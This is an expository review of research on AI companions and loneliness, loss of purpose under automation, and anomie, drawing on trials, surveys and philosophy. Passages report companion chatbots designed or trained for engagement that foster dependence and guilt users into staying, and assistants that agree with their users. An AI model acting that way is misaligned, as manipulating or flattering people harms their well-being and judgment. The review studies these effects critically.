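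The harm may have been small. The registered plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, called for a sample large enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and a change of 0.06 would move a typical person past only about 2 in every 100 others. The AI may also not have caused all of the harm. Fréget told Osmonbekov that such conversations might prolong rumination. Writing about one's problems in a diary for a month might do the same, but the trial had no diary group to test this.

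Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran an earlier four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. In March 2025 they reported several small differences between the groups, such as slightly less loneliness among people who used the voice versions (coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04). Those differences deserve little weight, because a later abstract, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

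People who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they chose how long to talk, so the chatbot may not be the cause. Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 out of 5 after the first week. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots made people more or less lonely overall.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's warmth makes people attached to it. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted it in different amounts to make five versions of the chatbot. The 2,028 participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a parallel trial, another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

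On the first day, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet people with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with cold ones, and at the end of the month they wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more. Wanting had partly separated from liking, much as in Berridge's rats. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04, too small to distinguish from zero). Participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

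Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of developing dependency, meaning they came to want the AI more while liking it less. But a quarter of people would show this pattern if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. About one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if they also discussed emotional topics.

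The most direct evidence that AI displaces human contact comes from blocking people's access to AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States, some for 14 days and the rest for one. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18 standard deviations more. Mood and broader well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely, though only 442 people answered that survey.

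Of these users, 84% mostly used ChatGPT for productivity, not company. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would normally have asked the AI. This supports the idea that useful activities have social side benefits, such as the conversation involved in asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet. However, participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have made a special effort to see people.

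These results are compatible. Fifteen minutes with an AI companion can be better than fifteen minutes alone, but a month of such conversations can still leave someone lonelier if they replace dinners with friends. The effect therefore probably depends on what the companion replaces. A housebound 85-year-old woman with few visitors has little company for it to replace. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

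People's preferences may also shift after they use a companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to choose between a human and an AI for a conversation about an emotional experience, then randomly assigned them to one. People rated the AI as better than the human only if they had chosen it. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had originally wanted. The researchers also analysed the 981-person trial and found that personal conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences from people towards AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues on this basis that people can drift into dependence through routine use, without looking for a companion. However, the humans in the choice experiments were strangers who texted for five minutes, so the results don't show that anyone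 would prefer an AI to an old friend.

Two of these trials used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the best models, and participants used them for only minutes a day. Future companions may give better advice and so do more good. They are more likely to share the problem of displacing human contact, because that doesn't depend on the companion being bad. If anything, a better companion would displace more. A company could address Li's point about giving support by making its companion seem to need the user. But Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika in which dependence often involved users feeling that they had to meet the chatbot's needs.

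### Lonely users

Surveys of people who already use companions cover longer periods than the trials, but lonely people are more likely to choose a companion. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, and that half of the lonely people and a tenth of the other 800 use a companion. Then 100 of the 180 users are lonely, or 56%, compared with 12% of non-users. It would look as if companions cause loneliness, although in this hypothetical example they have no effect on it. Even if companions made 20 of the lonely users no longer lonely, 44% of users would still be lonely.

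Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users published in Nature Human Behaviour. Just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the service, but slightly more than half described their chatbot as something like a friend, companion or romantic partner. More than 80% of the chat sessions donated by 244 users were mainly about emotional and social support. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense use was associated with lower well-being, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. Intense users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful had good well-being scores. The study surveyed users only once, so those with few friends may have been unhappy before they started using the app.

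Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who kept up intense use had lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with others in person. But the estimated links were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being at the same time, so people may also have turned to chatbots because they were seeing less of their friends.

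Repeated surveys are better at showing whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. People who felt emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, only the first link remained. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

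The study described by Aalto University, presented at the computing conference CHI in 2026, used Reddit posts instead of surveys. The researchers compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with their posts from the year after, and matched the users with similar people who didn't use it. After the first mention, the users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. The users also wrote more about their relationships. Matching people on their past posts removes many differences between them, but it can't account for events such as a bereavement the week before someone downloaded the app. In the interviews, people often said they had turned to companions during grief or after a relationship had broken down.

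The observational studies alone would be weak evidence of harm. They are more persuasive alongside the French trial and the experiment in which people gave up AI, because both of those assigned people at random, so lonelier people choosing the chatbot can't explain their results.

### Why dependence can pay

Charging a flat monthly fee weakens a company's incentive to maximise hours of use, but the company still profits from making customers attached, because they take longer to cancel. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company charges $20 a month for a companion. An ordinary customer costs $5 a month to serve and leaves after six months, so the company makes $90. A dependent customer talks more and costs $10 a month to serve, but stays for three years, so the company makes $360.

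Some companions seem to reflect this incentive. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes how human-like chatbots can make users feel guilty about leaving and pressure them to keep their accounts. Dora Zhao, one of the Stanford researchers, says that AI companions "are designed to promote engagement". This doesn't prove that any company set out to make users dependent. Developers often train models on what people prefer in a single conversation, which is when Kirk and colleagues found a warm chatbot most appealing, so a company can produce a model that encourages attachment without intending to.

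Kirk and colleagues examined 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The warmest version put off people in their experiment, so competition probably won't make models warmer indefinitely. But the moderate level of warmth that people found most engaging also produced the most attachment, and typical 2025 models were not far below it.

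Companies also have reasons to hold back. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits after the deaths of young users, and a reputation for harming teenagers is bad for business. These pressures are strongest when the harm is dramatic, since a customer who sees his friends a little less each year is unlikely to sue.

### Attempts to reduce dependence

Making a chatbot less warm seems to reduce attachment. Participants in the British trial who had cold versions were less distressed when conversations ended, and they came to like the chatbot a little more over the month. But their well-being was no better than that of people with warm versions. Among people who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Suddenly making an existing companion colder can also hurt the people who depend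 on it most, as the case of the user who grieved after an update shows.

In the same trial, restricting what a chatbot remembered about its user made little difference. Warm versions seemed personal even without memory of earlier conversations.

Chatbots could also encourage people to see their friends. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, about 23% of the text chatbot's messages reminded users of the value of human connection, and about 15% suggested social activities. The voice versions did this less, yet text users did no better than voice users. This suggests that reminders have little effect, though the versions also differed in other ways.

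The Stanford researchers are considering usage limits, and referring users to human support when their messages suggest they need it. The experiment in which people gave up ChatGPT comes closest to testing a limit, and Zhao and colleagues found that giving it up reduced loneliness. However, all the participants had agreed to stay off AI for $40 a week. After the block ended, the 14-day group reported using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

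## Loss of purpose when human effort is no longer needed

An AI companion gives its user attention but doesn't need his help. If AI systems became better than people at nearly everything, his employer, his neighbours and perhaps even his children might not need his help either. He could then live in comfort with nothing to do that mattered.

A person has a purpose when he is trying to do something, thinks it worth doing, and believes that his effort makes a difference. A parent up at night with a newborn can have a purpose without pleasure, and a food bank volunteer has one without pay. Pleasure and money don't guarantee purpose either. A wirehead, who gets pleasure from direct brain stimulation, has no purpose, and a lottery winner may have none. Shared norms tell people what others expect of them, but someone can know exactly what his town expects and see no point in any of it.

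Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, notes that people who write about work use the related word "meaning" inconsistently. It can refer to a feeling or to what someone's efforts achieve. A woman might spend every Saturday sorting clothes for a charity that then throws them away, and so feel useful when she isn't. Like the mother with the forged letters, she is worse off according to desire theory but not according to hedonism.

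### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if superintelligent AI arrived safely and society used it well. He describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose.

According to Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all the paid work, but people still have to exercise to stay fit and study to learn anything. Under deep redundancy, even those efforts have no practical point. Bostrom considers shallow redundancy a fairly superficial problem. His solution is a leisure culture that teaches people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature, games and conversation, and he gives historical examples of such cultures.

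Deep redundancy would affect much more of a person's day. A woman might now run three mornings a week to protect her heart and study Italian in the evenings. In Bostrom's examples, tiny robots condition people's bodies while they sleep, and AI-directed brain editing gives them new knowledge without study. She could then be fit and fluent without running or studying. She might still run because she likes the cold air, but she would have no other reason to go on mornings when she didn't feel like it.

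Bostrom applies the same reasoning to raising children, since a machine might comfort and teach a child better than a tired father could. But the father has a better reply than the runner, because his son may want him in particular, and a machine can't replace him in that respect, however skilled it is.

Bostrom thinks several sources of purpose would remain. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* orders them by how strictly a person defines cheating. Someone who only wants to avoid wireheading could spend their time appreciating art and scientific truths, perhaps with an enhanced mind. Someone who also wants a chance of failure could take up a sport. Climbers already ignore the helicopters that could carry them up Everest, so they could presumably ignore a machine that could teleport them there.

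People who want to make a difference to others are harder to satisfy. Bostrom suggests that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which would give the climber somebody to save. Alexander finds this gimmicky and suggests that playing in a competition one's community cares about would be more natural. For people with the strictest standards, as a last resort, Bostrom suggests ritual and honouring the dead. A robot can't fast on someone else's behalf, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her wish that they remember her.

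Alexander doubts that all of these would last. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift, and the gold medal would go to whoever missed the fewest sessions. If people could redesign their bodies, athletes would compete mainly over the rules. Religion might suffer too, because going to church could feel like a bureaucratic duty if a superintelligence could work out which religion was true.

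Alexander is more enthusiastic about Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls really can die. Someone would have to decide whether to rescue a dying climber who had changed his mind, and Alexander suggests that arguing about such questions could give people a purpose. His doubts about sport also depend on extraordinary technology, since the result of a Sunday football match would still be uncertain even if AI could do every office job.

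Whether these activities would be enough depends partly on whether a meaningful life has to do any good. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a person has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If human effort is entirely redundant, nobody can meet that condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good, something people would have more opportunity to do in his utopia than now. He also thinks immense pleasure and beauty might make up for any loss of meaning.

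Hammerton replies that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his view of meaning against its rivals or explain how to weigh pleasure against meaning. Readers who agree with Metz therefore have little reason to change their minds.

### Games, hobbies and being needed

The philosopher Bernard Suits offered an earlier answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but he accepts a rule against it because he wants to play golf. Suits argued that in a utopia where nothing needed doing, only games would remain. A carpenter who built himself a house when he could have one for nothing would be playing a game, and so would a scientist who refused to look up an answer already stored on a computer.

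On this view, better machines don't threaten games, because players have already chosen not to reach the goal in the most efficient way. Chess supports this, since millions of people still play even though computers have been better than the world champion since the 1990s. But most of those people have other things in their lives that matter, so they don't need chess to be important. Suits recognized this problem himself, and his main character, the Grasshopper, fears that many people would find life not worth living if they believed they were only playing games.

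John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about automation, is also hopeful about play. According to *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024), Danaher thinks AI could cut people off from intellectual and moral achievements, such as making discoveries or solving social problems. They would still have beauty and games, and might build meaningful lives around games in virtual worlds. Danaher also regards paid work as generally bad for people because of its hierarchies and lack of freedom. He argues that people could find excellence and community in hobbies and volunteering if jobs didn't take up their time. His argument about volunteering holds only under shallow redundancy, because under deep redundancy machines would do volunteer work, such as running a food bank, better than people.

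Amodei's view that people needn't be the best at something to care about it goes back to his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He observed there that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem particularly bothered by it. As an example, he said he might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, even though he knows others are much faster.

Amodei's argument is convincing about cycling, but people can be needed without being the best. A village doctor has a purpose even though the capital has better doctors, because those doctors can't be in every village. Once a better AI doctor is available everywhere, the village doctor is no longer needed, and telling her that she was never the best doesn't help. The argument therefore works better for hobbies and friendships than for vocations.

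In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that living beside far more capable minds, even friendly ones, could leave humans as minor characters in their own story. His example was the Culture, the utopia in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels, where citizens can do nearly anything they like but superintelligent Minds do the things that shape the future. Giving the citizens more games to play wouldn't solve this, because the games don't decide what happens to civilisation.

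The worry about losing purpose is weaker if AI stays under human control, since some humans would still make the large decisions. Most people have never had much say in those decisions and find purpose in smaller things. But a bricklayer today can at least think of himself as part of a species that runs its own affairs, and some people may care about that more than they realise.

Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe* (a eucatastrophe is a sudden turn of events that averts disaster), thinks the worry about losing purpose is exaggerated. He argues that particular meanings fade all the time and new ones replace them, so people might find life after superintelligence more meaningful than life today. He says work is meaningful only for a minority. Many other people enjoy some of the company at work but find the tasks tedious, and he thinks they could have the company without the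 tasks in something like an improved village. It doesn't trouble him that people whose every desire is satisfied would have nothing left to hope for, because he thinks hope distracts people from what is in front of them.

A survey described in SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) suggests that Chapman is right about the minority, but that the minority is large. The polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A third of workers were motivated by the job itself, and one in five said they would refuse to leave it even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. People might choose differently if they were really offered the money.

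For that minority, the existence of other good activities may not be much comfort. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that people can find meaning outside work, but argues that one source of meaning can't simply replace another. This is partly because society today treats a job as a sign that someone is a respectable member of it, and partly because people build their commitments over years and can't always transfer them by deciding to.

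One of Scripter's examples is the long-haul truckers whom self-driving lorries might replace. A man of 55 who has spent thirty years on the road may think of himself first as a trucker. He doesn't care about pottery and can't make himself care, even if it is a better pastime than driving. Scripter compares losing such a job to grief. A widower isn't consoled by the fact that there are many other kind and interesting women.

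This is a good argument about the people who live through the change, but a much weaker one about their grandchildren. Scripter accepts that people who have never known work may have nothing to mourn, and that some displaced workers will build new identities. The loss he describes could therefore be severe for a generation or two without being permanent.

### Achievement gaps

AI can also take the purpose out of a job without taking the job. Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates "achievement gaps", which are places where workers could once achieve something and no longer can. Their reasoning, as Scripter sets it out in his 2024 paper, has five steps:

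1. Achievement is an important part of meaningful work.
2. How much of an achievement something is depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person caused it, how much effort or commitment it cost, and whether he did it voluntarily.
3. Automation tends to reduce the value of what human workers produce, the commitment they have to make and their part in causing the result.
4. So automation tends to open achievement gaps.
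5. So automation threatens to make work less meaningful.

A translator who used to spend a year on a novel might now spend three weeks correcting a draft that an AI produced in minutes. The book is just as good for readers, but she contributed less to it and it took less of her time and effort. Danaher and Nyholm would call this "collaborative displacement" rather than "total replacement", because she still has her job.

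They also think the worker's remaining role matters. He may supervise the machine, maintain it or merely follow its orders. Their example of the last is an Amazon warehouse worker who collects goods along a route that an algorithm has planned and doesn't dare to second-guess it.

Scripter objects that step 4 could mean either that some achievements disappear or that workers end up with fewer opportunities for achievement overall. The first claim is plausible but not very worrying, because new achievements might make up for the old ones. The second needs a further premise, that automation destroys more opportunities for achievement than it creates, and Danaher and Nyholm haven't shown this.

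Scripter describes two ways in which automation could create opportunities. In an "achievement spread", a tool lets less skilled people achieve more. If AI gives a doctor in rural West Virginia the diagnostic accuracy of a leading hospital, a few specialists lose their edge, but many more doctors save patients they would have lost. In an "achievement swap", a tool frees people to do something else worthwhile. An economist told him that statistical software had replaced onerous calculations with model building, which is equally difficult but more enjoyable. Bank tellers similarly moved from handing out cash to advising customers when cash machines arrived.

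Scripter also doubts that the warehouse worker has lost an achievement, since choosing a route between shelves was never much of one. But he has lost autonomy, which may be a worse loss.

The difficulty with achievement spread is that a tool can make a job too easy. Scripter imagines a company whose technology lets ordinary people cure any disease with a touch. The cures would be wonderful, but hardly achievements for the people performing them. He replies that medical AI won't be like this in the near or middle term, because diagnosis is only one part of a doctor's work and the rest remains hard.

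Scripter's objection is strong if AI takes over only parts of jobs, but much weaker if AI can do whole jobs. The doctor comes close to curing with a touch if AI also chooses the treatment, performs the operation and consoles the family.

### A machine that lowers the meaning of a job without being used

Danaher and Nyholm's argument concerns machines that employers adopt. In *Replaceable but Employed*, a working paper from July 2026, the economist Joshua Gans proposes that a machine can reduce the meaning of a job merely by existing. Besides pay, workers in his model value producing something useful and knowing that their own performance made a difference. A machine that could do the job doesn't make the work less useful, but it reduces the difference the worker makes, because the work would get done without her.

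Suppose a laboratory technician could earn 100 in a job that means nothing to her (the figures are made up for illustration). She values the usefulness of her tests at 10 and the difference she makes at 20, so she accepts the laboratory job for 70. Then a company demonstrates a machine that can run the same tests. The tests are as useful as ever, but she now values the difference she makes at only 5.

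| | Before the demonstration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being useful | 10 | 10 |
| Value of making a difference | 20 | 5 |
| Lowest pay she will accept | 70 | 85 |
| Cost of the machine | 80 | 80 |
| Cheaper for the hospital | Technician | Machine |

The machine costs 80, which is more than the 70 the technician used to cost but less than the 85 the technician costs now, so the hospital buys it. The technician takes the other job for 100 and is exactly as well off as before. The hospital pays 10 more for its tests than it used to, so overall the invention has made people worse off by 10.

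If the machine cost 90, the hospital would keep the technician and pay her 85. Everyone would do the same work as before, and the total loss would be larger, at 15.

The hospital bears the loss in both cases because the technician can demand higher pay. If she had a fixed contract at 80, which is 10 more than she originally needed, she would bear part of the loss herself. The machine would take away meaning she values at 15. She would absorb 10 of that loss, but she would leave unless the hospital raised her pay by 5.

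In the model, inventors can also profit from the damage. If an outside company supplies the machine at a cost of 80, it can charge the hospital just under 85 and keep nearly 5. Gans calls the harm a "meaning externality" because the company doesn't pay for it. Publicity alone can raise the fee, since a famous machine weakens the worker's sense of making a difference even if it works no better than an obscure one. The company may even prefer to automate meaningful jobs. Automating a dull job that pays 84 would earn it less than 4 if that machine also cost 80, even though the job pays more than the technician's original 70.

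Gans counts lost meaning as a real loss even if the meaning rested on a mistake. But if the technician felt irreplaceable only because she hadn't heard of the machine, some people would say she was better off learning the truth from the demonstration.

A more serious objection is that people may not think about their work this way. The technician probably had colleagues who could have run the tests just as well, and she may still have been proud of her work. A father usually enjoys reading to his daughter just as much even though her mother could do it. If people care mainly about having done something themselves, rather than about what would have happened without them, the 20 might fall to 18 instead of 5, and the hospital would keep its technician.

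Gans cites evidence that machines can reduce workers' sense of meaning, but that evidence concerns machines employers had already installed. According to SmarterArticles, Milena Nikolova and colleagues (2024) combined worker surveys with data on industrial robots in 20 European countries. Robot use rose by an average of 389% between 2005 and 2020, which corresponded to a 3.5% loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. That loss is small relative to the increase in robots, but an AI that can do most of a worker's job may threaten their sense of purpose more than a robot that welds car doors.

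### What has happened to workers so far

AI is reaching jobs that people like. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares how satisfying and meaningful workers across occupations find their jobs with how easily machines could do them. The jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying by 2013 estimates, but this pattern weakens or even reverses with estimates from 2023, because AI now threatens tasks in jobs such as teaching and therapy.

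*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) finds that the tasks within jobs most exposed to AI are disproportionately those that workers associate with creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work. The paper warns of "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment. However, exposure only means that AI could do a task. A teacher who enjoys writing lesson plans loses that enjoyment if she hands them over to AI, but she could instead keep writing them and hand over the attendance records.

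*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu et al., 2025) describes four online experiments in which about 3,500 people did office tasks such as writing emails and brainstorming. AI improved the work. But when people who had used it moved on to a different task without it, their interest in the work for its own sake fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%.

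The experiments measured a change between two short tasks, so they can't show whether people feel less purpose after a year of working with AI. Part of the effect may also be contrast, just as washing up by hand feels worse to someone used to a dishwasher.

Kommersant's *Трудоголизм связали с угрозой автоматизации* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes a survey of 337 technology workers in China, published in Frontiers in Public Health on 24 November 2026. Respondents who worried more that technology would replace workers were more prone to overwork, especially if they considered their work meaningful. Those prone to overwork showed more signs of burnout a month later.

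The researchers measured burnout only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had increased. Anxious people may worry more about AI and also work longer hours. People who fear losing their jobs may be worried about rent rather than purpose, although rent alone wouldn't explain why the link was stronger among people who found their work meaningful.

One widely reported result deserves no weight. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper reporting that an AI tool had made materials scientists far more productive and that 82% of them had become less satisfied with their work. MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the research.

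The best long-run data on well-being are more reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) followed German workers in a large national survey from 2000 to 2020 and found no clear decline in well-being or mental health among people in occupations more exposed to AI, and some signs of better physical health. It did find small declines in life and job satisfaction when exposure was measured by workers' own reports of how much AI they encountered at work. But the data end two years before ChatGPT appeared, so hardly any of these workers had seen a machine that could do most of their job.

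## Anomie: the weakening of shared norms and daily structure

Anomie is a state of society in which shared norms no longer guide or limit what people want. It differs from one person's loss of purpose. A trucker who loses his job to a machine may lose his purpose even though everyone around him still agrees on what a decent life looks like. In an anomic society, that agreement is gone, and neither he nor the people around him know how much money is enough or what they owe their neighbours.

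### Durkheim and Merton

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim introduced the idea in his 1893 dissertation, part of which appears in abridged translation as *Division of Labor, Book 3* (Durkheim, 1902). He thought people with specialised jobs normally hold together because they need one another, as a baker needs a miller. Marks (1974) points out in *Durkheim's Theory of Anomie* that anomie enters only late in this mostly optimistic book, to explain abnormal cases. Durkheim argued that people develop rules for dealing with one another through long contact. When markets spread across the world and factories replaced workshops, producers lost sight of their customers and workers moved away from their employers. These changes came too fast for people to settle their conflicts of interest.

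In *Suicide* (1897), Durkheim claimed that sudden prosperity can produce anomie just as sudden poverty can. Suicides in Vienna rose from 153 in 1873 to 216 in 1874, after a financial crash. But in Italy, where industry boomed and wages rose after unification in 1870, the suicide rate also rose, from 29 per million in the late 1860s to about 41 in 1877. Suicides in Prussia rose by 13% in 1850, when wheat was cheaper than in any other year between 1848 and 1881, though they should have fallen if hardship were the cause.

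He explained this by arguing that human wants have no natural limit. An animal stops eating when it is full, but the human body sets no limit on the desire for comfort or luxury. Society has to set one, through a general sense of what a workman or a clerk can reasonably hope for, and people who accept that limit can be content. A crash pushes people below the level they are used to. A boom makes the old limits obsolete before new ones have formed, so people want more than they can get and compete harder for it.

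Durkheim's figures are weak evidence for this. He chose the episodes himself, and unification changed much besides wages in Italy. Luo and colleagues (2011) found that American suicide rates between 1928 and 2007 mostly rose in recessions and fell in expansions. An ordinary expansion is much milder than the upheavals Durkheim had in mind, so this doesn't refute him, but his claim about prosperity is less secure than his claim about ruin. His limits also had a drawback, since under them workmen were not supposed to hope for what their employers had.

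The American sociologist Robert Merton blamed culture for excessive wants, whereas Durkheim had blamed human nature. A culture sets goals, such as getting rich, and approves certain means, such as hard work. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, Merton (1938) argued that anomie follows when the goal matters so much more than the means that people use whatever works. One of his examples is a man who knowingly cheats at solitaire because he has come to care more about winning than about playing.

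Merton described five ways in which people respond to a culture's goals and means:

- Conformity: they accept both.
- Innovation: they pursue the goal by forbidden means, such as fraud.
- Ritualism: they give up on the goal but keep following the rules.
- Retreatism: they abandon both and drop out.
- Rebellion: they try to replace both.

*Anomie and Strain* (2003) separates two theories that Merton treated as one. In one, norms weaken across a whole society. In the other, people who lack an approved route to success become more likely to break the rules. An unemployed man who steals may still believe that stealing is wrong, in which case only the second theory applies to him.

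Suppose AI made a country rich and the government paid everyone a good income. Durkheim would expect people to want more and more. Merton would expect trouble only if work stopped being a way to earn a fortune but people kept admiring those who had earned one. Some might then turn to gambling or fraud, and others might give up. In Merton's view, the country could avoid this if its people came to admire something other than making a fortune.

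Anomie often accompanies troubles such as alienation and loneliness but differs from them. A warehouse worker who follows an algorithm's route all day may be alienated, meaning that his work feels foreign to him, but he knows what his employer expects. A widow can be lonely in a village with many shared customs. Conversely, many people in an anomic city could be sociable and absorbed in their own projects but no longer share any standards for judging one another's conduct.

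### How AI could weaken norms

Paid work gives people a shared schedule. A choir can rehearse on Tuesday evenings because most of its members finish work by six. If AI did most of the work, the members would have more free time but fewer fixed commitments, and no evening would be the obvious time to rehearse.

Work also links effort to reward. Parents tell their children that if they study and work hard, they can support a family, and children listen because it is roughly true. Suppose AI makes an accountancy degree worthless between a student's first year and her last. She learns that effort has little to do with reward, and her younger brother may decide not to study. A new norm could replace the old one, such as earning respect by looking after others. But people usually adopt a norm after seeing how it works out for those who follow it, and this takes years.

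The speed of change therefore matters more than the final state. If AI transformed the economy once and then stopped, the anomie would probably pass. If it transformed the economy every few years, each new rule might be out of date before people had settled on it. In 1897, after a century of upheaval, Durkheim thought trade and industry had already reached this condition. Yet industrial societies later developed trade unions, pensions and the weekend, so norms can form even while technology keeps changing.

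Personalised media and advice could also leave people with fewer shared expectations. If neighbours each watch films made just for them, they have fewer characters and scandals to argue about, and such arguments are one way people learn what others will tolerate. Advice could have a similar effect. If two brothers disagree over who should look after their mother, and each asks an AI assistant that tends to agree with its user, both could come away sure that they have done enough, whereas an aunt would have told them both the same thing.

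This part of the mechanism is the most speculative, and AI could instead strengthen shared norms. Hundreds of millions of people consult a handful of models. If everyone who asks one of these models how much to spend on a wedding present gets the answer £100, that may become the norm. But Durkheim held that a limit restrains people only if they respect the authority behind it, and there seems to be little reason to defer to an assistant that changes its answer on request.

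### Jahoda and Marienthal

Much of what researchers know about losing daily structure comes from studies of unemployment. In the early 1930s, the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town where most people had lost their jobs when its one factory closed. The residents had more free time but did less with it, and they borrowed fewer library books than when they had been working. The men walked slowly along the main street and had trouble saying how they had spent the day, while the women still had households to run. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman from the study who longed to return to the factory and said it was "not only for the money".

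Jahoda later distinguished the obvious function of a job, which is to provide an income, from five hidden or "latent" ones:

- Time structure: a job divides up the day and the week.
- Social contact: it brings people together with others outside their family.
- Collective purpose: it connects them to aims larger than their own.
- Status and identity: it gives them a recognised place in society.
- Regular activity: it makes them do things.

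Durkheim's picture of boundless desire does not fit Marienthal very well. Many families there lowered their hopes until they wanted almost nothing, which is closer to Merton's retreatism. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) cites a 1938 review of more than 100 studies from the Depression, which similarly found that unemployment tended to make people apathetic rather than politically radical.

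The unemployed of Marienthal were also very poor, and a study of one town could not show how much of their apathy came from losing work rather than wages. This matters because people in a world made rich by AI might lose only the work.

### Work compared with money

Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and income in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who were not legally allowed to work there. They randomly assigned the refugees to three groups for eight weeks. One group did a small job, a second received the same money without the job, and a third received only a token fee for answering surveys. The workers walked around their part of the camp four times a day, three days a week, and recorded on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbours were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day and paid 450 taka ($5.30) a week, probably enough to double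 what a refugee could consume.

Compared with the third group, the workers improved by 0.21 units on an index of mental and social well-being that included depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. The cash group improved by 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The workers were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work. About 70% were willing to do it without pay, and 55% preferred unpaid work to earning $2.50 for answering a short survey.

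The reasons for the improvement are less clear, and Jahoda's functions explain surprisingly little of it. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference to their well-being. The workers had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, and the extra conversations took place on their days off. The two groups also reported spending their time in much the same way.

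The clearest difference was in how valuable people felt to their families. Men felt more valuable when they worked and less valuable when they received cash for almost no work, while women felt more valuable in both cases. This suggests that the job helped men meet the norm that a man should provide for his family. But the researchers could not randomize most of these factors, so other explanations remain possible.

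The experiment is strong evidence that work can be worth more than its pay, but weak evidence that this is true in rich societies. The refugees had fled ethnic cleansing and had little else to do, and 78% of them screened as depressed at the start. The same work, counting neighbours, might not benefit a retiree in a rich country who has other ways to fill the day.

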